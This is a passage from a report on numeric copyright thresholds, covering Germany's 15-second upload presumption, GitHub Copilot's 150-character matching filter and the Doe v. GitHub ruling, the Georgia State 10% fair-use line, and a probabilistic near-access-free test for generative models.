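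These figures include alterations made for any reason. Pex counted speed changes of at least 1%, which would shorten a three-minute song by about two seconds, and pitch changes of at least a hundredth of a semitone. Sped-up songs had also become fashionable on TikTok, and record labels were releasing their own. The highest share in 2023, 55.47%, was on SoundCloud, where many users post DJ mixes, and DJs routinely change the speed of a track to fit the next one.

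Pex also has a commercial interest in showing that altered music is common. But it could count only the music its software recognised, so the true share may be higher. The reports show that large numbers of uploads differ slightly from the recordings they use, but they can't show how many uploaders made the change to avoid a claim.

### Why German lawmakers chose numbers

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes large upload platforms responsible for what their users post. Platforms must make their best efforts to keep a work off the site if its owner asks them to, but they must not prevent users from posting lawful material. These duties conflict because platforms have to filter automatically, and a filter that finds a film clip can't tell whether the user is quoting it in a review or simply copying it. Brieske and Peukert (2022) note in *Coming into Force, not Coming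 into Effect?* that in 2021 both the European Commission and an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought no technology then available could make this judgement to the standard the law requires.

The few countries that had implemented Article 17 by mid-2021 had mostly copied its wording, as Reda and Selinger (2021) observe in *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17*. That left platforms to reconcile the two duties. Germany added conditions that software can mostly check. The Court of Justice rejected Poland's challenge to Article 17 in April 2022. According to the journal version of *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, the court accepted the limit on users' freedom of expression because of the article's safeguards.

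The German parliament passed its law, the Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz or UrhDaG, on 31 May 2021, and the law took effect on 1 August. The enacted text is available from a society that collects royalties for composers, as GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021). Sections 9 to 11 presume that an upload is lawful if it meets three conditions:

- It contains less than half of another person's work, or of each work if there are several.
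- It combines that material with other content.
- The use is minor, or the user has flagged it as lawful.

A use is minor if it takes up to 15 seconds of a film or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text or 125 kilobytes of a picture, and is either non-commercial or brings in only insignificant income. Users may show whole pictures. The limits apply to each work separately, so one video can contain 15 seconds from each of several songs.

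The presumption can be rebutted and doesn't create a new right to use short clips. The use must still fall under an existing copyright exception, such as quotation, parody or pastiche. The numbers only determine what happens until a person has looked at the case.

### From the 2020 draft to the 2021 law

The federal justice ministry (BMJV) published an earlier, more generous version in June 2020 as a discussion draft, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts*.

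| | Draft of June 2020 | Law of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Film or sound | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Text | 1,000 characters | 160 characters |
| Picture | 250 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes |
| Effect of staying within the limit | The use is lawful | The law presumes that the use is lawful |
| Limit on flagged uploads | A flag may be obviously wrong if at least 90% of the upload matches | The upload must contain less than half of the work |

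The text allowance shrank most, to less than a sixth of its size in the draft, but the change from an exception to a presumption probably matters more. The draft would have let a non-commercial user post 20 seconds of any song without a reason, and the owner could not have objected to the length. Under the law, the owner can still show that no exception covers a 10-second clip.

The law also uses a different measure from the draft, which the last row of the table doesn't show. The draft measured the share of the upload that matched, while the law measures the share of the work that the upload contains. Content ID offers owners both measures. If a ten-minute video includes a whole three-minute song, the match is 30% of the upload, far below the draft's 90%, but the video gets no presumption under the law because it uses the entire song.

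### Complaints and payment

A platform that publishes an upload under the presumption must tell the copyright owner at once. The owner can file a complaint with reasons. The platform must then let both sides comment, and an impartial human must decide within a week. The upload stays online in the meantime.

The law makes two exceptions for owners who can't wait. A trusted owner can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and the owner declares that leaving it up would substantially harm the work's commercial value. Reda and Selinger call this the "red button". Owners of films and live broadcasts can also ask platforms not to apply the presumption until the first showing has ended, which keeps clips of a football match from circulating during the match.

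Platforms must pay authors appropriate remuneration for uploads that they publish under the presumption. Authors can claim it only through a collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many authors. The user pays nothing. The platform isn't liable for an upload while a complaint about it is pending, and afterwards it owes damages only if it culpably broke the rules of the complaint procedure.

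These provisions affect how much a user gains by staying within 15 seconds. Suppose a user makes a non-commercial video with part of a four-minute song that its owner has asked the platform to block.

| Length of the clip | What the platform does | Position of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | Publishes the video without a flag | Not liable for copyright infringement until the complaint procedure ends |
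| Over 15 seconds but under 2 minutes | Publishes the video if the user flags the use as lawful | No such protection, and repeated false flags cost the user the right to flag |
| 2 minutes or more | Can block the video automatically | Can complain after the block |

A user who goes over 15 seconds has to make a declaration and loses a temporary protection from liability. The author's right to payment stays the same, because platforms must pay for flagged uploads too. Going past two minutes, or half the song, matters more because the presumption ends there. A user who knows some copyright law and is sure that the video is a parody therefore has little reason to trim the excerpt to 15 seconds, but some reason to keep it under half the song. Someone who doesn't know the law, or who has no exception to rely on, has more reason to trim.

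For very short works, the half limit is stricter. A user can take less than ten seconds of a 20-second advertising jingle, and less than 100 characters of a 200-character poem.

### A private line and a public one

The German limits are the same for every work and every platform that the law covers, and changing them takes an act of parliament. Anyone can look them up and edit a clip to fit.

Each copyright owner sets its own Content ID limits, and a limit may apply to a single song. The owner can change a limit at any time, and the change applies to all existing claims under that policy. A fan who has kept a clip to four minutes and 50 seconds can lose the video if the owner lowers the limit to three minutes. *Learn about Content ID claims* explains how to remove matching material but gives no length below which a claim would lapse. Like the Chinese students who couldn't be sure which score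 their university would see, uploaders have a reason to leave a margin. The check during uploading reduces their uncertainty by showing whether a version is likely to draw a claim.

An owner can also adapt a private limit to the work, for example by allowing 30 seconds of a song before its release and running advertisements on longer uses afterwards. The German legislature had to pick one number for pop songs, symphonies and news footage. But an owner has no duty to consider users, and may block every two-second clip on YouTube. The German law exists partly to stop such policies from removing lawful uploads.

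Whether it has done so is uncertain. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from the websites of eight platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, at four points between July and November 2021. They checked for six duties under the law, and no platform clearly met all of them. None clearly offered users a way to flag an upload as lawful before publication. The most notable changes helped copyright owners instead, as several platforms expanded the tools owners can use to have works blocked.

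Brieske and Peukert attribute this to the penalties. A platform that fails to block infringing uploads may have to pay damages to the copyright owners. For wrongly blocking lawful uploads, the law provides only for a court order, which a users' association can seek if the platform does it repeatedly. The study covers platforms' published terms, which may differ from what they do. It ended less than four months after the law took effect, so it doesn't cover what platforms have done since.

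### Do clips gather just below 15 seconds?

Brieske and Peukert made no test uploads and measured no clips, and Mills counted changes in speed and pitch but not length, so neither study answers this question. YouTube's 2023 report breaks claims down by how owners made them and how disputes ended, but not by match length.

Data on the lengths of matches probably exist, because a system that applies limits in seconds has to measure how long each match is. Section 19 of the German law gives researchers access to platforms' data on how they detect and block content, unless the platform has an overriding interest in refusing. The platform may charge for its costs. A researcher could use this right to ask for the lengths of matches in German uploads.

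A cluster of clips at 15 seconds would be hard to interpret by itself. If a music label wants a full-length track available in Shorts on its release date, YouTube requires the label to allow Shorts that use 16 seconds or less of it. Clips may therefore gather near 15 seconds even in countries where the German law doesn't apply. A researcher would need to compare Germany with a neighbouring country before and after August 2021. Even then, if the platforms never built the 15-second rule into their filters, users would have gained little by trimming clips to fit it, so the absence of a cluster would not show how people respond to such a threshold.

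### Arguments for and against the numbers

The main argument for the limits is that they protect people who don't know copyright law. Reda (2020) points out in *In copyright reform, Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* that flagging an upload as lawful requires solid knowledge of the exceptions. A length limit lets somebody post a meme or a short reaction video without that knowledge. Reda and Selinger regretted that the limits had shrunk since the draft, but still thought the presumption gave predictable protection to parody, remix and quotation.

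It is harder to establish how many lawful uploads need this protection. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a post on the legal publisher's blog, cites 3.7 million disputes over Content ID claims in the first half of 2021 as evidence of over-blocking. The 2025 figures are higher. But the totals include disputes over claims that only place advertisements on a video, and owners now choose advertisements for more than nine claims in ten. The German presumption deals only with blocking, so the number of disputes overstates the problem the presumption was meant to solve.

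A commentary on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, called the 20-second exemption the most criticised provision of the draft and predicted that the government would revise it. One problem was that EU law had no explicit exception of this kind, although Reda thought academic work had shown that the exemption was compatible with EU law. The final law avoids this problem by presuming that a short use falls under existing exceptions.

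Length is also a poor proxy for harm. Fifteen seconds may be a trivial part of a symphony, but a goal of that length may be the only part of a football match that most people want to see, and the presumption covers it once the live broadcast is over. File size is an even worse measure for pictures, since it depends on compression as well as on what the picture shows. Reda raised a different problem with the requirement that a use be non-commercial, since it's unclear how a platform could automatically check whether a user is making money.

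An uploader who puts 15 seconds of a hit song behind a holiday video, without intending parody or quotation, gets the same presumption as a music critic. The owner can rebut it only by noticing the video and writing a complaint, and few owners will do that for one clip among millions. In such cases the limit works in practice much like the exception the ministry first proposed. This is easier to accept because authors are paid even if the owner doesn't complain.

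The limits give some users too little protection. Reda and Selinger note that the half limit excludes a person who lawfully quotes a whole work, such as a short poem in a review, from the presumption. The presumption also doesn't prevent mistakes that begin with a false claim of ownership, as with the NASA footage. A channel that shows an entire public-domain film has used more than half of it, so a filter that wrongly lists the film as protected can still block the upload. Section 18 deals with these cases after the fact by requiring anyone who intentionally or negligently has such a work blocked to compensate both the platform and the user.

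## GitHub Copilot's 150-character filter and the demand for identical copies

YouTube's filter checks users' uploads for other people's recordings, while GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source software, built a filter to check its own product. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Its language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learned from billions of lines of public code and sometimes reproduces them. Much of that code comes with an open-source licence. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling in a lawsuit over Copilot, describes the usual condition that anyone who copies or adapts the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Programmers complain that Copilot leaves all of this out.

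GitHub opened Copilot to the public in June 2022 and soon added a setting called "Suggestions matching public code". If the user chooses "block", Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, and withholds the suggestion if about 150 characters match, or roughly two to four lines. A much lower threshold would probably block stock phrases that thousands of programmers write independently. GitHub estimated that about 1% of suggestions contained a match with the training code longer than about 150 characters. The estimate leaves out shorter matches and altered copies.

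A nearly identical copy can pass a filter that looks only for unbroken stretches of 150 matching characters. If a suggestion reproduces a 600-character function but changes the 150th, 300th, 450th and 600th characters, no matching stretch is longer than 149. Those four changes are less than 1% of the text. Renaming a variable has much the same effect, because the name usually occurs in several places, and the program still works exactly as before. GitHub's documentation mentions near matches as well as matches, so the real filter may catch some of these copies, but the programmers who sued GitHub describe it as a filter for verbatim text only.

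Students can rework a thesis after they see its similarity score, but Copilot users can't rework a blocked suggestion because they never see it. GitHub could adjust the text instead, since it controls both the model and the filter.

### A setting that decides who pays for a lawsuit

A company that uses Copilot could face a copyright claim over code that Copilot suggests. In its December 2022 terms for business customers, GitHub promised to defend them against such claims only if they had switched on all of Copilot's filters. The terms in use in 2024 required only that the 150-character filter, listed as Duplicate Detection, be set to "block". Microsoft made a similar promise in September 2023 to customers of its own AI assistants who kept the built-in safeguards on.

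The 150-character limit thus became part of a threshold in a contract. It creates a notch for customers, because a company has a legal defence only if the filter is on. If GitHub's estimate is right, a customer who keeps it on loses only about one suggestion in a hundred.

The condition depends on the setting, not on how much code the customer copies. A customer who has chosen "block" meets it even after receiving a 600-character function with a few names changed. GitHub then bears the legal cost of whatever its filter lets through, which gives it a reason to catch altered copies too, at least if courts would hold customers liable for them. Its own liability under another law gave it the opposite incentive, because the judge in the Copilot lawsuit held that the law applied only to identical copies.

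### The law on removing copyright notices

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that had developed Copilot with GitHub. They did not rely on ordinary copyright infringement, which in the United States turns on substantial similarity. They relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, or DMCA, which protects *copyright management information*: the author's name, the copyright notice, the licence terms and similar details attached to a work. The section forbids three things if nobody with the right to do so has agreed to them:

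- intentionally removing or altering this information
- distributing the information while knowing that someone has removed or altered it
- distributing a work, or copies of it, while knowing that someone has removed or altered its information

The person must also know, or have good reason to know, that the act will help or hide an infringement. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, even if the owner cannot prove a loss. Crusey (2025), in *Section 1202(b) and AI*, notes that plaintiffs seldom used the section until the recent lawsuits against AI developers. The size of the awards explains some of its appeal. In their first complaint, the programmers assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one offending suggestion. They counted three violations per suggestion, for the missing name, notice and licence, which came to $9 billion at the minimum award.

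Several American courts had held that a claim under section 1202(b) fails unless the copy without the notice is identical to the original, a rule lawyers call the *identicality* requirement. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, describes it as a comparison between the original work and the work said to be missing the information. The reasoning starts from the word "remove". If someone photocopies a page and cuts off the author's name, the rest of the page is unchanged. If the text differs, it may be a new text that never had a name on it, and the author's remedy is an infringement suit.

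### An allegation that Copilot's output avoids the filter

In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal district court in Northern California, let most of the case go ahead but told the programmers to improve several claims. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on 8 June, contained four examples in which Copilot had allegedly reproduced their code. They described two as "essentially verbatim" and two as modified, and alleged that modified copies were more common than verbatim ones.

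The programmers offer an explanation for this in paragraphs 133 and 134. They call the filter worthless against modified copies and claim that GitHub benefits from its failure to catch them. They point to *temperature*, a number that controls how a language model picks each piece of text. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the piece it rates most probable, so it tends to repeat memorised passages word for word. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable piece, which may change a variable's name or the wording of a comment. The programmers allege that GitHub chose a temperature that produced "small cosmetic variations" as often as possible. Customers would then receive code that worked like the original but never set off the filter, while GitHub could keep saying that verbatim copying was rare.

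In this report's terms, the programmers are accusing the party that set the line of cosmetic adjustment. No court has tested that allegation. They made it "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove, and the judge dismissed the DMCA claim before anyone had to produce evidence. There are also innocent explanations. Copilot adapts its suggestions to the code in the user's file, including the user's chosen names, so a memorised function would often come out slightly different at any temperature. A setting above zero also lets the tool offer several alternatives. To prove the allegation, the programmers would need GitHub's internal records of why it chose the setting.

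In a mainly legal response, the defendants argued that output that differs from the programmers' code is not a copy with a notice removed, and that the programmers had not identified any identical output. Judge Tigar agreed in January 2024. Because the programmers described most of the output as modified, their account of how Copilot avoided the filter counted against their claim.

The developers tried again, arguing that models memorise more as they grow. On 24 June 2024 the judge dismissed the DMCA claim for good. Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reports that he accepted that the developers had not identified a "single example of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work". He also gave little weight to a study of memorisation in language models by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, because it did not concern the developers' own code and reported that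 Copilot rarely emits memorised code in ordinary use.

### The appeal

On 27 September 2024 Judge Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal before the rest of the case finished. The question on appeal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's litigation page *Doe 1 v. Github*, is whether the first and third prohibitions in section 1202(b) "impose an 'identicality' requirement".

By then the defendants had softened their position. When they opposed the early appeal, they spoke of a "substantially identical" copy. In their July 2025 briefs, GitHub and Microsoft called the identity requirement a strawman and argued that the law requires the actual removal or alteration of information from an existing work. The programmers objected that this was a new theory and said they met it anyway.

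At the hearing in San Francisco in February 2026, the judges pressed the programmers on whether they had suffered any harm. Courthouse News reports that Judge Eric Miller wanted to see a realistic possibility, not just speculation, that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' own code without attribution. Their lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, emphasised the earlier training stage, when the defendants copied code from GitHub and, he said, stripped the notices from it.

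The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled on 16 September 2026 in an opinion by Miller. It decided three points:

- The programmers had *standing*, the right to bring the case, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.
- They had no DMCA claim over Copilot's output. Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it, did not remove information from a copy of an existing work. They created new works that had never contained it.
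- The court would not consider the argument about training, because the programmers had forfeited it by failing to raise it properly.

The court therefore affirmed the dismissal. On the last point, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the opinion as saying that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about inputs. The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether a developer breaks the law by deleting notices while preparing training data.

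### Removal in place of identity

In affirming the dismissal, the panel asked whether the defendants had removed or altered the information on copies of existing works, but it did not require the copies to be identical. *Doe v. Github* (2026), written for CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, quotes the central passage, under which a plaintiff must show more than that a similar or derivative work lacks the notice. But CCIA also acknowledges that the ruling does not automatically protect substantially similar works, and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

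Suppose a company copies a file from GitHub, deletes the author's notice and renames some variables. Under a strict identity requirement, the renaming would defeat the claim. But under the panel's test, the company has still removed a notice from an existing copy, and the close resemblance helps to prove it. The developer of a language model that produces a word-for-word copy, however, is in a better position than before, because an exact match is no longer enough by itself. The programmers had alleged "essentially verbatim" and even identical output, and still lost.

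The table compares what the rules mean for a 600-character function that Copilot reproduces without its notice.

| Rule | Exact copy | Copy with enough names changed that no 150 characters match |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's filter set to "block" | Withheld | Shown, unless the filter treats it as a near match |
| Identity requirement | The DMCA claim can go ahead | The DMCA claim fails |
| Ninth Circuit's test | The claim fails without facts showing that someone removed the notice | The same |
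| Typical open-source licence | Attribution required | Attribution required if the code is a derivative of the original |

### Why identity is the easiest line to stay under

If a rule covers only identical copies, its limit is 100% similarity, and changing one character is enough to get below it. Some authors in the thesis model started too far above the limit for cutting to be worthwhile, but no copier is far from a limit of 100%. Raising the penalty to $25,000 or to a million dollars doesn't change what the copier has to do, because a trivial edit is still the easiest way to escape it. Software can even make the edit unintentionally, since a model that samples its words will change a few by chance.

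STM, an association of scientific and technical publishers, made a version of this argument to the appeal court when it joined the Authors Guild and other groups in a brief supporting the programmers. They argued that requiring identical copies conflicts with the wording and purpose of section 1202 and with treaties the United States has signed. STM adds that written works are especially vulnerable to alteration. A copier can easily swap a few words in an article and keep everything a reader would want from it.

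Some public-interest groups nevertheless defend the line. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, argues that section 1202 covers information that someone has removed from an existing work and doesn't create a general right to attribution. EFF made its case to the appeal court in a joint brief with Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy. The brief argues that the line is meant to be narrow (EFF and Public Knowledge, 2025). They say that if a missing notice on similar text could lead to a minimum award of $2,500, a programmer who wrote a common routine in a common way would have to worry about claims from everyone who had written it earlier. EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers.

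In *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the Stanford Law Review, Bersh (2026) reads the section more broadly, as a duty to copy a work's notice along with the work. Bersh still proposes an identity requirement for language models, which would allow claims only over output that exactly matches the training data. This would preserve the claim where copying is hardest to deny and remove it where the output only resembles an earlier text.

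An easily avoided line does less harm when the law provides another remedy. Copyright owners can still sue for infringement over near copies, so section 1202(b) does not have to catch them. EFF points out that these programmers did not claim the generated code infringed their copyright. But infringement suits are harder for many volunteers, because American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue, and defendants can argue fair use. If an unregistered author's code comes back with two variables renamed, losing the DMCA claim may leave the author only a claim under the licence.

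### What is left of the case

The DMCA claim was one of three that had survived, and the other two are for breach of contract. In their 2023 complaint, the programmers alleged breaches of the open-source licences and of GitHub's policies, including its terms of service. Duane O'Brien, the executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the licence claim is still before the district court. That claim doesn't require identical copies, because the common licences require attribution for derivatives too. Renaming variables therefore wouldn't be enough to avoid it, but the programmers would still have to show that the output derives from their code and that the licence binds whoever produced the output.

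Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the open-source charity Software Freedom Conservancy, warned in the same article against reading too much into the decision. A better-argued complaint about training might end differently. CCIA also writes that the ruling gives no blanket defence for AI-generated code.

On 17 September 2026, the day after the ruling came out, Anthropic, another AI company, told the judge in *Concord v. Anthropic* about it. That case is music publishers' lawsuit over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the decision bears on the publishers' DMCA claim and offered to file a short additional brief. Both sides had asked for judgment without a trial, and a hearing was due on 21 October. In mid-October, PayAuthors listed nothing as decided.

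The ruling should help Anthropic if the publishers' claim rests on lyrics that its model Claude produced without a notice. It would help much less if the publishers can show that Anthropic stripped notices from the lyrics before training, because the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on that argument. The publishers also claim ordinary infringement of 499 lyrics, which a ruling on section 1202(b) does not affect.

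## Attempts to put a number on similarity in copyright law

The music publishers' claim over 499 lyrics is an ordinary infringement claim, which in the United States depends on *substantial similarity*. That test is a standard, and American courts have never attached a percentage to it. But one trial judge set a percentage for a closely related question, and computer scientists have since proposed formulas for AI systems.

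### What a plaintiff has to show

To prove infringement, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to its original elements. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes a Supreme Court example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither has infringed, although any matching program would score the poems at 100%.

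Copyright also protects only an author's expression, so anyone may reuse the ideas, facts and methods in a book. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Anne Nichols had written a play about a Jewish father and an Irish father who quarrel and whose children marry. Universal later made a film with the same story, but the court held that such a general outline was only an idea.

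Before comparing two works, courts set aside the parts that nobody owns. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that what remains affects how close a copy has to be to infringe. A news article that mostly reports facts has "thin" protection, which covers little more than word-for-word copying. A novel has "thick" protection, so someone who rewords all of it may still infringe by taking its characters and plot.

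Courts compare works in different ways. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) note in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* that some courts break the works into elements while others judge the "total concept and feel". In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff has to show similarity under both an objective comparison of specific elements and a judgement of how an ordinary audience would see the works. Any single percentage limit would need a definition of what it is a percentage of, and a limit that suited a novel would be wrong for a news report.

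### The 10% line at Georgia State University

The trial judge's percentage concerned *fair use*, a defence that excuses some copying of protected expression. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken relative to the whole, and the effect on the market. Three academic publishers had sued officials of Georgia State University, which had paid nothing for the digital book excerpts it made available to students. The judge held that the amount taken favoured the university whenever it was at most 10% of a book, or one chapter of a book with ten or more chapters. After weighing all four factors, the judge found fair use in 43 of 48 instances.

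The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, rejected the 10% line in October 2014 in *Cambridge University Press v. Patton*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Cambridge Univ. Press v. Patton* (2014), the court held that the trial judge should have assessed each work separately and considered the quality of each excerpt as well as its length. The university had argued that 10% was only a starting point. The appeal judges replied that it had worked as a safe harbour, and that applying the same starting point to every excerpt would also be wrong.

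In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. That was only 0.15% of the 200,000-word manuscript, but the court considered those words the "heart of the book".

A percentage also depends on what counts as the whole. The publishers argued that when each chapter of an edited book has its own author, each chapter is a separate work. Copying a 30-page chapter from a 400-page book would then be copying 100% of the work, compared with 7.5% by the university's measure. The appeal court kept the whole book as the measure, but only because the publishers had raised the point too late.

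There was also no obvious reason to draw the line at 10%. Guidelines for classroom copying that accompanied the 1976 Copyright Act allow an excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10% of a prose work. Congress meant these figures as the minimum that fair use allows, though the publishers cited them as a limit. In lawsuits over photocopied course packs, other courts had counted excerpts as short as 5% against the copiers, but those copiers were commercial copy shops.

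When the case went back, the trial judge weighted the factors at 25% for purpose, 5% for the nature of the work, 30% for amount and 40% for market effect, with adjustments for unusually strong or weak showings. This time the university won 44 of the 48 instances. The appeal court set that result aside too. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Cambridge University Press v. Albert* (2018), it told the judge not to "apply a mathematical formula at any step".

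The third attempt came in 2020, when the trial court in *Cambridge Univ. Press v. Becker* held that copying 37 pages of one book, or 5.98% of it, was not fair use. The pages were not the heart of the book, but they were mostly the author's opinions and evaluations, and widespread unpaid copying could have cost the publisher substantial licence income. Anyone relying on the 10% line would have thought the excerpt was short enough to be safe.

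The judge chose the line after the copying was done, so nobody can have trimmed these excerpts to fit it. If the line had survived, professors could easily have aimed for it just by counting pages.

### Fifty words as evidence

Courts still consider numbers as evidence. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in Northern California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta had made fair use of thirteen authors' books when it trained its Llama language models on them. PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training* reports that even prompts designed to make Llama recite its training data produced no more than 50 words from any plaintiff's book. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, the judge concluded that such tiny portions did not threaten the market for the books.

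Chhabria did not turn 50 words into a limit. The ruling gives no reason to think that Meta would have lost at 60, or that another company would be safe at 49 if its 49 words were the heart of a poem. Meta also won because its purpose was very different from the authors' and because the authors had almost no evidence that machine-written books would reduce their sales. He thought the argument about lost sales would often defeat AI companies in other cases.

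Meta had some control over the count of matching words. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) reports that the company gave its models further training to keep them from memorising and reproducing certain text. That is a real change for the book market, since a model that can't recite a novel can't replace it. But a count of matching words, like GitHub's 150-character filter, does little to detect rewording.

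It is unclear how much weight other courts will give the ruling. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told a New York judge that OpenAI was wrong to rely on *Kadrey* in its request for judgment without a trial.

### Summaries of news and summaries of novels

That judge, Sidney Stein, reached opposite results on ChatGPT's summaries of news and of fiction. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) notes that he found summaries of news articles not substantially similar to the originals. In October 2025 he let a group of authors go ahead with a claim over summaries of their novels. He relied on two outputs about books by George R.R. Martin, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT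 Outputs* (2025) quotes his reason, that a summary kept the tone of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes".

The difference between thin and thick protection accounts for both results. Text-matching software would not separate the two cases, because a summary in fresh words scores close to zero whether the original is a news report or a novel. News publishers can still succeed where the wording matches. In 2025 another court let them pursue the AI company Cohere over summaries, some of which had allegedly copied entire paragraphs, according to the law firm Miller Johnson (2025).

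Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, reported in May that copyright owners still had to make a plausible case for substantial similarity before a claim over AI output could proceed. The same year, a New York judge dismissed, for the time being, a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from his work. The artist had not shown substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

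These rulings on outputs all came early in the lawsuits, when a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so they don't establish that any particular output infringes.

### A limit measured in bits

Vyas and colleagues proposed a number that doesn't require anyone to compare two texts. They start from the rule that nobody infringes a work they have never had access to. Their method compares an AI model with a "safe" model, trained without the work in question, and asks how much more likely the AI model is to produce a given output. In the stricter of their two main versions, a model is *k-near access-free* if the following holds for every protected work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*:

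*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × *q*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with output *y*, and *q* is the probability that the safe model for that work does. If *k* is 0, the model is never more likely than the safe model to produce any given output. Each increase of 1 in *k* doubles the permitted ratio of *p* to *q*. The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs that are substantially similar to a work.

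Suppose that, for some prompt, the safe model has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of producing a near copy of a certain poem by accident.

| *k* | Highest permitted probability of a near copy | Expected near copies in a billion answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 950 |
| 30 | 1 in a thousand | 980,000 |
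| 40 | 1 | 1 billion |

A limit of 40 has no effect, because it allows the model to copy the poem every time, though a real model with that value might never do so.

Longer works are easier to protect, since the safe model's chance of producing them by accident shrinks with every word. If it guesses each word with a probability of 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, it produces an exact 50-word passage with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰ and a 200-word passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A *k* of 10 makes copying either passage practically impossible, while a *k* of 1,000 permits the model to recite the 200 words on every request. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that the guarantees Vyas and colleagues reported ranged from about 10 to 1,000. Vyas and colleagues don't say which value is acceptable and expect the answer to differ between,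 say, poems and images.

Training a separate safe model for each work would be far too expensive, so the method splits the training data in half and trains one model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. A combined model then gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they all add up to 1. If the first model outputs poem A half the time and the second outputs poem B half the time, the combined model outputs neither, because each poem has zero probability under one of the two models.

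Another of their algorithms uses *k* as a threshold while the model is generating. It draws an output, compares the two probabilities, and draws again if the ratio is above 2ᵏ. Because this cut-off is abrupt, they also wrote a smoothed version, in which the chance of rejection rises gradually as the ratio goes above 2ᵏ. With *k* at 20, the first version always discards an output whose ratio is 2²¹. The smoothed version keeps it half the time, and keeps one with a ratio of 2²⁵ one time in 32.

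### Objections to the safe model

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such tests are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because the law often allows, and even encourages, authors to draw on earlier works. A model may learn from a play whose copyright has expired, take facts from a history book, or write a parody. The Supreme Court treated the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" as a parody that could be fair use, but a model that had never encountered Roy Orbison's song would be very unlikely to write that version.

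Choosing safe models trained on the song doesn't solve the problem, because the output must stay within the limit for every protected work, including works unrelated to Orbison. If the safe model for any one of those works wasn't trained on "Oh, Pretty Woman", it gives the parody a tiny probability, and the limit blocks it.

The test is too lenient when a model learns protected expression from another work that contains it. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph counts as safe for the photograph, yet its output could still infringe Goldsmith's copyright. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) also object, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, that it is no defence to say you would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

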